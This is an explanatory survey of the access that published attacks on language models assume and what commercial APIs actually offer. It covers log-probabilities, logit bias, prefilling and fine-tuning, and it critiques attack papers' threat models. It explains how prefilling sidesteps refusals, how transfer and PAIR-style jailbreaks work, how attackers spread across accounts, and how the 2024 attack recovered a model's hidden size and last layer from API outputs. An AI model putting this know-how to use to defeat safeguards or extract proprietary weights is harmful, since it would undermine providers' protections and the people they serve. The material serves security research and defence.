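# The access that published attacks on language models need, and the access that real deployments give

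## Levels of access and the ways models are offered

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and many add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for prohibited content. Researchers have published many attacks on these systems. Some get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and others extract information its owner wanted to keep secret.

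Every such attack assumes a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The assumed access ranges from holding the model's weights on a private machine to typing into a chat window. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of models offered as services and finds that each line of research uses its own threat model, rarely placing it in a common picture of the system. That makes it hard to tell which results apply to which product. Matching results to products requires two scales. The access level is what an attacker can read or change in a model, and the deployment tier is the way a company offers the model.

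### What a caller can see and change

At each step a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of only four tokens and had to continue "The capital of Australia is".

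| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 83.1% | −0.19 |
| Sydney | 2 | 11.2% | −2.19 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 4.1% | −3.19 |
| a | 0 | 1.5% | −4.19 |

With **text only**, the caller sees one word, most likely "Canberra". To estimate how likely the other words were, the caller has to repeat the query and count the answers. Estimating the 1.5% in the last row with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 6,500 calls, assuming the provider samples from the unmodified probabilities.

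**Log-probability** access replaces those calls with one. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* defines a log-probability as the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, so a value near 0 means high confidence. In the last column, "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ by 2, exactly as their logits do. Log-probabilities therefore expose the logits up to one unknown constant, and attacks that recover weights start from this fact.

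**Logit bias** lets the caller change a chosen token's probability by adding a number between −100 and 100 to its logit before sampling, according to AI SDK's *OpenAI Provider*, the documentation of a programming toolkit. Adding 5 to the logit of "Melbourne" raises its probability from 4% to 86%, and adding 100 makes the model output almost nothing else.

**Prefilling** means that the caller writes the opening of the model's answer. Anthropic explains in its API reference that if the last message in a request has the assistant's role, the response continues directly from that message. In the example, the caller could write "Sydney" and the model would continue from that wrong start. This matters for refusals because a model that would have refused in its first words must instead continue from words the caller has written.

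A **fine-tuning service** adjusts a model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the labels on examples the customer uploads. Google's older tuning documentation allows up to ten million text examples for one Gemini model. A customer who uploaded enough sentences ending in "Sydney" would raise the logit for "Sydney" in every later request, without a bias or a prefill. The customer can observe the changed model's behaviour but never sees its weights.

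A **gradient** is the direction in which a small change of input or weights most changes the output. If the quantity to reduce is $-\log p$ of "Sydney", its derivative with respect to each logit is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the target token. This gives 0.83, −0.89, 0.04 and 0.02 down the table. Anyone with the log-probabilities can calculate these four numbers. But finding which change of wording would move the logits in the desired direction requires the weights, because the numbers must be carried back through the network's layers.

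Access to the **full weights** includes everything above and also lets someone read the model's internal activity, retrain it, remove its refusals, and run it without an external filter. A provider could in principle return gradients through a research interface without releasing the weights, but none of the commercial offers described below does so.

Several newer models no longer offer the intermediate kinds of access on this list. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 records that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples. A developer posting as J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that log-probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on its successors; a reply on Google's forum said that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return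 them. Some newer models have also dropped prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it for enforcing formats and keeping a character in role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models reject it on every cloud that serves them, as the agent-software company Agno noted in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash does not support it either, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*. An attack that needs a feature these models lack cannot be run on them, though it may still work on older models.

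### Jailbreaks and extraction

A jailbreak is an input or setting that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse or used filters to block. The attacker uses the model to get the answer.

Extraction attacks take something from the model itself. Parameter extraction recovers some of the weights, and the version Zhou and colleagues describe needs log-probabilities. Training-data extraction gets a model to repeat passages it memorised, and needs only text access. Capability extraction also needs only text access, because the attacker collects a great many answers and trains a second model on them. This training is called distillation, and it is adversarial when the first model's owner forbids it.

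The distinction matters for defence because a classifier that looks for dangerous requests can catch a jailbreak but may miss a distillation campaign, where each question may be ordinary mathematics or programming. Anthropic warns that a copied model can inherit capabilities without the safeguards built around the original, in which case misusing the copy would not require a jailbreak.

### How companies offer models in late 2026

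In **consumer chat** products such as ChatGPT, the user gets text and little else. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's infrastructure, so the company sets the filters, keeps the records and can close an account.

A **developer API** (application programming interface) gives programs the same kind of remote access. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 November 2026 announce Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Customers must accept 30-day data retention for the model unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic can restrict or ban an organisation, or a single end customer of a company that resells its API. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's agent work while supported requests run, and can stop a conversation for review.

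**Fine-tuning services** remain available from Google, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve one. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. The tuned model stays on Google's cloud, where Google can log its use and cut off the customer. OpenAI shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and lapsed users on 2 July. Its remaining customers can create no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Their existing tuned models will keep running after that date, until OpenAI retires the base models.

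**Vetted access** gives users extra capabilities or looser safeguards once the provider has checked their identity and purpose. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes can use it. Google offers Gemini 4 Neon for cyber to defensive security projects on the allowlist of its Fairwind Program. This variant's model identifier includes the word "permissive". OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work has two parts. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models, and Red, which needs separate approval, adds purpose-trained models for tasks such as exploit validation and penetration testing. In each case the provider still runs the model and can withdraw permission. Classifiers may be looser, so providers rely more on the identity check.

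**Cloud and private hosting** splits duties between the model's developer and the host, sometimes confusingly. Google Cloud offers Claude Fable 5.2 in two forms. In one, Anthropic operates the API and Google handles sign-in and billing; in the other, Google manages the service. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Anthropic's terms apply to Claude models on Google's platform, Google enforces them with its own monitoring systems, and prompts and responses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can be kept for up to 30 days.

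For Google's own models outside its "frontier" category, Google states that authorised employees may review flagged prompts and that repeated abuse can end a customer's access. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this prompt logging by default, so one customer's prompts may be logged while another's, sent to the same model, are not. In a fully private deployment, which Zhou and colleagues describe as common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights are hosted in an environment that the customer controls or audits. The customer may then be responsible for filters and logs, and what the provider can still switch off depends on the contract and on who holds the machines.

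**Downloadable weights** let people run a model without going through its provider. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, names DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as capable open models that anyone can run on hardware they choose and tune further. He says the best Chinese models, all of them open-weight, have historically been six months to a year behind the leading closed ones, though some measurements show recent releases are competitive on some tasks. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a classifier or keep a log, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

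**Stolen weights** give the holder the same powers without the owner's consent. The best-known case was more like a leak than a theft. In February 2023, Meta began granting researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case, and the weights were circulating online one week after it started taking requests. After such a leak, the owner can pursue the people involved but has no technical means of disabling the copies.

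The table compares the access levels with these tiers. It adds a row for an open-weight model that a third party serves, because this case differs from those in both adjacent rows.

| Tier and example | Text | Log-probabilities, logit bias | Prefilling | Fine-tuning | Gradients, full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat: ChatGPT | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Developer API: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | No log-probabilities on GPT-6 Astra | Not on Claude since 4.6 | Only through a separate service | No |
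| Fine-tuning service: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | No log-probabilities | No | Yes | No |
| Vetted access: Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes, in some programmes with looser safeguards | As in the developer API | No | As in the developer API | No |
| Closed model on a cloud: Fable 5.2 on Google Cloud | Yes | As in the developer API | No | As in the developer API | No |
| Open-weight model on a third party's API | Yes | Host decides | Host decides | Host decides | Not from the host, but downloadable elsewhere |
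| Downloaded weights: DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen or leaked weights: LLaMA in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why the levels do not form one ladder

It is tempting to read the table as a staircase. An influential early attempt at a scale took that form. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wanted to replace the crude choice between "open" and "closed". Her gradient has seven levels:

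- Level 0: fully closed
- Level 1: a published paper only
- Level 2: query API
- Level 3: modular API, which shows researchers more of the system
- Level 4: weights for download by approved applicants
- Level 5: weights for download by anyone
- Level 6: fully open, with every component public

Brammer's gradient shows how easily a developer can revoke access. A developer can withdraw API access when a new vulnerability turns up, can do little once approved applicants have downloaded a model, and can do nothing about a fully open release. But Brammer herself called the gradient reductive, and the offers of 2026 show that it can't always rank one kind of access above another. Her modular API gives researchers a closer view of the model but prevents them from modifying it. A Gemini 3.8 Flash tuning customer can change the model but can't see its log-probabilities, while someone calling the older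 Gemini 2.5 Flash could read log-probabilities but not change the model. Zhou and colleagues likewise decline to rank their six classes of attacker by strength.

A safeguard classifier is a separate program from the model, so it protects the model only where somebody runs it. When a third party serves an open-weight model, users may have only text access, the lowest level in the table, and still face no outside filter. Users of Claude Fable 5.2 also have text access, but with Anthropic's safeguards around the model. Two experiments that both report "black-box access" can therefore differ in whether they test a model alone or a model with safeguards.

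Callers may not know exactly which model a hosted endpoint is running. Gao and co-workers, in an audit cited by Zhou and colleagues, examined 31 endpoints serving Llama models in mid-2024 and found that 11 gave output distributions different from those of Meta's reference weights. A jailbreak result from such an endpoint may apply to a compressed or altered version of the model.

Full access to one model does not give an attacker access to another. An attacker can compute gradients on a downloaded model, the surrogate, and try the resulting input on a closed one. Zhou and colleagues list this attack's requirements as surrogate gradients and text access to the target. Its success depends on transfer, the chance that an input built for one network also works on a different one. The target may also have a classifier that the surrogate lacked.

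### Budget, accounts, identity and time

Most threat models specify only the attacker's level of access, although Zhou and colleagues also include a query budget for their text-only attacker. On a hosted service, the number of accounts an attacker has, the identity behind them and the time available matter about as much.

Cost is usually the smallest obstacle to an attack. At Fable 5.2's prices, 10,000 attempts with 500 tokens in and 500 out cost $240. Hidden reasoning can be ten times as long as the visible answer, which would raise the cost to a little over $2,000 if the provider charges for it as output. In three categories, including biology, Anthropic has also charged since 24 September 2026 for refusals that arrive before any output. Rate limits are more restrictive than price, though spending more can raise them. OpenAI automatically moves organisations up through its three usage tiers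 as they buy more credit.

Ten thousand attempts from one account are also easy to notice, so a serious attacker will want many accounts. Providers have begun to guard against the use of many accounts. For example, Fable 5.2 returns reasoning records that can be reused in later requests, but only from the account that produced them or one linked to it. This makes it harder to split one conversation across several accounts.

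Providers used to see a reseller as one large customer and couldn't tell apart the thousands of people using it. Anthropic introduced profiles for individual end customers on 20 October 2026, and Google made a similar per-user label generally available on 11 November. Both let the provider act against one person without cutting off the whole reseller. But the reseller supplies the label, so a banned user can get a new one by signing up again under another name, unless the reseller checks.

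With thirty days of logs, a provider can find a slow attack campaign after the fact. The provider may also replace the model while an attacker is still working on it. OpenAI replaced the model behind its "chat-latest" name in August and again in October 2026, and it will shut down GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027. Downloaded weights do not change unless their holder changes them. An attacker who has them can fail a hundred thousand times without losing an account or leaving logs with anyone else, and is limited only by their hardware and the time they are willing to spend.

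## What attack papers assume

The complaint that published attacks assume too much access is older than attacks on chatbots. It comes from adversarial machine learning, a field that studies how to fool or copy models such as spam filters and image classifiers. In July 2022, researchers and practitioners met at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, to discuss the security of such models. Some people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess", and they seemed unworried by most published attacks.

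For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a model to make mistakes. A security company then gave them data from its deployed phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

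"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" claims more than this evidence can support. If an attacker had successfully used gradients to make a page look harmless, the detector would have passed it with confidence, and it would not have been among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, but nobody can prove it yet.

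Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own working time. Most attack papers measured the attacker's effort in queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues note that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

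*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of people who run AI systems about what outsiders can access. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners completed all or part of the questionnaire. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both access to the model itself and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs. The survey also compared the number of queries outsiders may send with the number published attacks need.

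| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

(The remaining 19.1% of practitioners gave no answer.)

Two thirds of the papers describe attacks that need between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only 12% of the practitioners chose a limit in that range, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit. About 29% of the systems allow at least 100 queries, including those with no limit. Attacks can also do worse on a live service than in the laboratory. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports this for image classifiers behind cloud APIs, where common mistakes in earlier experiments had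 inflated the attacks' efficiency.

None of this applies directly to language models. Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the answers mostly describe models that companies built or adapted themselves. A company can hide a fraud detector from outsiders, but language-model API providers sell queries to the public, and publishers of open-weight models deliberately give everyone white-box access.

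### A count of 120 studies

For language models the most detailed count dates from November 2026. Zhou and colleagues, whose classes of attacker the previous section used, searched four bibliographic databases for work up to June 2026. The searches returned 2,316 records, or 1,487 without duplicates. Titles and abstracts narrowed these to 268, and full reading removed another 177:

- 74 dealt with something other than models offered as a service
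- 51 reported neither an experiment nor a formal analysis
- 33 only reviewed other work or argued a position
- 19 repeated a paper already in the set, in another version

The references and citations of the remaining 91 papers, and some targeted searches, added 29 more. The final set contains 52 attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences.

The first author coded every study for its type, the kind of attacker, the security goal at stake, the part of the service involved and the systems used for testing. The second author independently coded a random 30. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

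$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.94 for the type of study but only 0.71 for whether a defence had faced an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.71 corresponds to agreement in 83% of cases. The figures on adaptive testing are the least reliable in the study, both because of this lower agreement and because a random sample of 30 would include only about a dozen defences.

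| What the study counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with a query-only attacker | 65 of 120 | 54.2% |
| Studies with a supply-chain attacker | 5 of 120 | 4.2% |
| Studies with a fine-tuning customer as attacker | 3 of 120 | 2.5% |
| Attack and measurement studies that include a production service | 45 of 70 | 64.3% |
| Defence studies that include a production service | 15 of 50 | 30.0% |
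| Defences of model behaviour with a full adaptive test | 5 of 20 | 25.0% |

Of the other 15 defences of model behaviour, seven had a partial adaptive test and eight had none. This gap is serious because researchers later used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences and got past all of them.

Researchers test attacks on production services more often than defences because anyone with an account can attack a live product, but an outsider can't install a new defence inside it. Zhou and colleagues classify 20 of the 50 defences as ones that customers could deploy on their own, and the other 30 as needing the provider. Sorting their table of defences by this criterion shows that researchers tested 12 of the 20 on a production service, about the same rate as for attacks, but only three of the 30. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about how most provider-side defences perform in use,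 and only the providers can supply more.

### What the count leaves out

The query-only class, which accounts for the 54.2%, includes attacks that need more than a chat window. Zhou and colleagues define a query-only attacker as someone who gets text and "optionally log-probabilities or embeddings" (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They also include jailbreaks computed on a surrogate model, which require gradients from that second model. Their separate list of 25 attack classes is more informative about access. Eleven of the classes need only text from the target, two need log-probabilities, and one needs text plus surrogate gradients. The others need different kinds of access, such as control of a web page that the model will read or a view of network traffic.

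Zhou and colleagues include only three studies with a fine-tuning customer, two attacks and one defence. The threat may be neglected, but this count is weak evidence of how many such studies exist, because two of their decisions lowered it. They excluded work on open-weight models that requires direct modification of the weights, which leaves out the large literature on refusal removal. They also took only a representative sample of studies on model behaviour, because there were too many to include, and attacks that fine-tune away a model's refusals belong to that sampled group.

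The choice of papers affects the largest category's share too. The set contains 53 studies of model behaviour, while the revised version of *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 272 papers on prompt security alone, up to May 2026. (An SoK, or "systematization of knowledge", is a type of survey common in computer security.) If Zhou and colleagues had added another 100 jailbreak papers whose attackers can only query the model, the share of such attackers would have risen from 54% to 75%, and that of fine-tuning customers would have fallen to 1.4%. The percentages describe this set of papers, as Zhou and colleagues say, and are not a survey of the field.

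In the list of attack classes, 22 of the 25 have the label "tested on a production service", because a single representative study is enough for a class to get it. The label also doesn't expire. The extraction of weights through log-probabilities still has it, even though Zhou and colleagues report that providers restricted the features this attack used. The date of the test and the exact model matter more than the label for deciding whether an attack threatens a product today.

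### One word for several kinds of access

Another problem with surveys that sort attacks by access is that the usual labels have no fixed meaning. Hong and colleagues use the most common definitions, in which a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a gray-box attacker also gets limited signals such as log-probabilities, and a white-box attacker has the parameters, architecture and gradients. But their classification of attacks has only two main branches, black-box and white-box. It puts attacks that manipulate token rankings or log-probabilities in the black-box branch, with a note that they are really gray-box. It puts malicious fine-tuning in the white-box branch, next to direct edits of the weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service, who never sees the weights, is therefore in the same category as someone who has downloaded the whole model.

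Hong and colleagues offer a better remedy in their test platform, PromptSecurity. They treat each result as a measurement of one combination of model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge (the program that decides whether an answer was harmful). The platform checks that the model allows the access an attack needs, and stores the settings and the number of queries with each output. They applied it to 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences. Readers can look up what an attack needed to reach a given success rate, which they can't learn from a label like "black-box".

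Other surveys cover access in less detail. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers only black-box and white-box attackers. It explicitly excludes fine-tuning and prefilling, two of the access levels that differ between products.

*From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng, 2026), a survey unconnected with the 120-study count, classifies 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers. Its "model accessibility" heading records whether the attacker's helper model and the target are open or closed, not what the attacker must be able to see. The survey therefore describes PAIR, in which a second model rewrites a request until the target complies, as assuming "unrestricted model accessibility", meaning that PAIR works on open and closed models alike. PAIR needs only the target's text replies, so its access requirements are among the lowest in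 the survey's table. The survey uses white-, gray- and black-box labels for only one family of attacks, those that exploit a model's tendency to carry on from the way an answer begins, and 14 of the 43 methods in the table have such a label.

Individual papers use different terms for the same access. When an attacker can send requests and read the replies but sees no probabilities, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) calls the access black-box. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls it gray-box, and reserves "black-box" for an attacker who can submit inputs but learns nothing from the target. *One Leak Away* (2025) uses "no-box" for an attacker who gets no feedback at all.

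Papers use different names for access that includes the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls it black-box, *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "grey-box", and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it "restricted white-box access". Collecting "black-box" results would therefore mix attacks that work on every chat product with attacks that need log-probabilities, which many new models don't provide.

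Attack papers have long used different labels for similar access. Apruzzese and colleagues found that one paper called its attacker "white box" and another called its attacker "gray-box", although both attackers knew nearly everything about the model except its training data.

### Checking one paper's access claim

Since the labels are unreliable, it is safest to compare what a paper requires with what a provider offers. *Reward Stealing Attack*, from October 2026, is a good example because it sets out to "definitively prove the practical relevance" of its threat model. It argues that leading services hide a model's parameters but typically expose the top log-probabilities, and that the attack needs only these. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position.

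*Reward Stealing Attack* tested its attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded on 75% of requests from one standard set of harmful requests and 60% from another, compared with 53% and 35% for an older method. The paper's description of the interface was accurate for these models.

They are no longer typical, however. As the previous section described, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3.x models do not return log-probabilities, and GPT-4o will soon leave the API. The attack may well work on the models it was tested on, but the paper's claim that leading services typically offer the access it needs was already out of date for GPT-6 Astra when the paper appeared.

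Reading log-probabilities does not change a model's answer. To steer the answer, the caller needs another means, such as a logit bias, a prefill or many repeated samples. The paper's access paragraph mentions only log-probabilities, but whether this kind of attack can run on a given model also depends on whether the caller can steer its answers. Providers have also been withdrawing some of the features that allow this.

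Wang and colleagues report high success on "24 leading LLMs", but 21 of these were open-weight models, most of them attacked with gradients. The three closed models were two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and one of GPT-4 Turbo. On those, the attack used log-probabilities to guide its search and succeeded on 80% to 92% of requests, after an average of 205 to 282 queries. So few queries would cost little on any model that still returned log-probabilities.

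Even a model that returns 20 log-probabilities reveals less than "access to log-probabilities" suggests. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) simulated this limit on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model whose full output is available for comparison. It tested a method for diagnosing safety failures that tracks the scores of a list of words typical of refusals. Only 2% to 3% of the listed tokens appeared among the top 20, too few for the method to work reliably. The attack by Wang and colleagues tracks only one token, and they found it fairly simple to get that token among those returned. Two papers can therefore both assume access to log-probabilities when one needs a single number and the other needs numbers for almost the whole vocabulary.

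*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* assumes access much closer to what real deployments give. Its attacker sends requests through a standard API and gets back only text, without weights, log-probabilities or internal state. An ordinary paying customer has this access. The attacker also needs models to run the attacks, and the study used open-weight Qwen models, with their refusals removed, on local machines.

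## What API outputs reveal about parameters and training data

In March 2024, two research groups independently showed that API settings meant for developers exposed part of a closed model's weights. Their attacks used logit bias, usually together with log-probabilities, and relied on a final computation step that almost all language models share.

### Why outputs reveal the last layer

By the time a model chooses a token, it has turned the whole prompt into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with $V$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $h$ columns. Multiplying this matrix by the hidden vector $x$ gives the logits:

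$$z = Wx$$

A logit vector has $V$ entries, but it is always a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$, and $h$ is much smaller than $V$. So the logit vectors for all prompts lie in an $h$-dimensional subspace.

Suppose a model with a four-token vocabulary has $h = 2$. One prompt gives the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, and another gives 1, 3, 0 and 2. Every other logit vector must then be a multiple of the first vector plus a multiple of the second. If a third prompt gives 5 for each of the first two tokens, both multiples are 1, so the remaining logits are 1 and 2.

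An attacker who doesn't know $h$ can find it by collecting logit vectors for $n$ prompts and setting them side by side in a matrix $Q$. If $X$ holds the $n$ hidden vectors, then

$$Q = WX, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. It normally rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches $h$, then stops. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, proved that the final rank equals $h$ exactly when $W$ and $X$ both have rank $h$. In practice, rounding errors blur the stopping point, so the researchers computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop.

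"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" tested its method for recovering a model's hidden size from API outputs on six open models whose hidden sizes were known. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation recovers the last layer, up to an unknown transformation. It yields $WA$, where $A$ is some invertible $h \times h$ matrix. The logits can't settle what $A$ is, because a model with last layer $WA$ and hidden vectors $A^{-1}x$ would produce the same outputs:

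$$(WA)(A^{-1}x) = Wx$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 8,192, the last layer has about 819 million parameters, or about 1.2% of a 70-billion-parameter model. The unknown matrix has about 67 million entries, equivalent to 8% of the layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, which are not linear.

### What the attack cost on production models

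No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let the caller add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias moves a token into the top five, and the caller can then subtract the known bias from the result. Log-probabilities give only the differences between logits, so the caller uses one of the five tokens as a reference and learns four new logits per query.

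For a vocabulary of 100,000, that means 25,000 queries for one logit vector and about 205 million for the 8,192 vectors needed to recover the whole layer. Finding only the hidden size $h$ takes about 17 million queries, because it requires the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens on slightly more than $h$ prompts.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five of its models.

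| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, and then deleted the data. Their abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this is an estimate for the "instruct" version. The estimate for the chat version is four times as high.

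Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, applied the same rank argument to another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost they estimated at under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. But they put the hidden size at 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank. From this they inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters.

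Both guesses are uncertain. OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two for hidden sizes, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536. Three times that is 4,608, which is within the range that Finlayson and colleagues observed. Outsiders can't check the size in Carlini and colleagues' paper, because OpenAI asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo sizes.

Learning a model's last layer harms only the model's owner, and not by much. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, although it might help with other attacks. A competitor who wants the model's abilities gets further by training on its written answers.

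Finlayson and colleagues argue that the method does more good than harm. The subspace that a model's outputs fill works as a signature. In their tests on Pythia-70M, an output fitted the subspace of the training checkpoint that produced it, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. A customer who had recorded a provider's signature could therefore notice a silent update, or catch a host selling someone else's open model under a new name. A mismatch does not rule out a renamed model, however, because a dishonest host can change the signature by slightly fine-tuning the model.

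### How providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them of the attack. The paper says only that the changes prevent it or make it more expensive. By July 2026 the specific queries it used were gone from major models, according to Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*

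Removing log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attacks, because a caller can use logit bias to raise a token's score until it becomes the model's top choice, and so measure how far below the top score it was. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities. Removing logit bias stops every attack in both 2024 papers. Some customers use logit bias to constrain a model's output, and Carlini and colleagues suggest letting them submit a list of forbidden tokens instead, which would keep some of the feature's usefulness without allowing the attack.

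The newest models mostly withhold log-probabilities, but the 2024 attack can't be the whole explanation. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, more than a year after the attack became public. Later a developer complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had stopped working on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The reply to J_Kvt, mentioned earlier, gave no reason for dropping log-probabilities.

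OpenAI's API seems to return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that no reasoning model had returned them since o1-preview. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, and the code they posted had reasoning switched off. In some cases they got them only for the chosen token, because requesting several alternatives caused server errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels for that model from "low" to "max", with no setting that turns reasoning off.

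OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, still describes logit bias and up to 20 log-probabilities per token, with a warning that support differs between models. According to a comparison in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), Anthropic's Claude API returns no probabilities and Gemini returns the top 20, though the Gemini entry is out of date for the 3.x models. An outsider who needs log-probabilities from a closed model in late 2026 therefore has to use an older one, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.4 with reasoning off.

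A provider that wants to keep returning scores can add noise to them, but simple noise fails. Boyle and colleagues tried several kinds:

- A fixed offset for every prompt does not hide the rank.
- An attacker can average away fresh random noise, which lost its effect after about 40 repeats of each query.
- Multiplying the logits by random factors ruined the quality of the output, and the hidden size was still visible.
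- Noise sorted to preserve the ranking of the tokens gave the hidden size away by itself.

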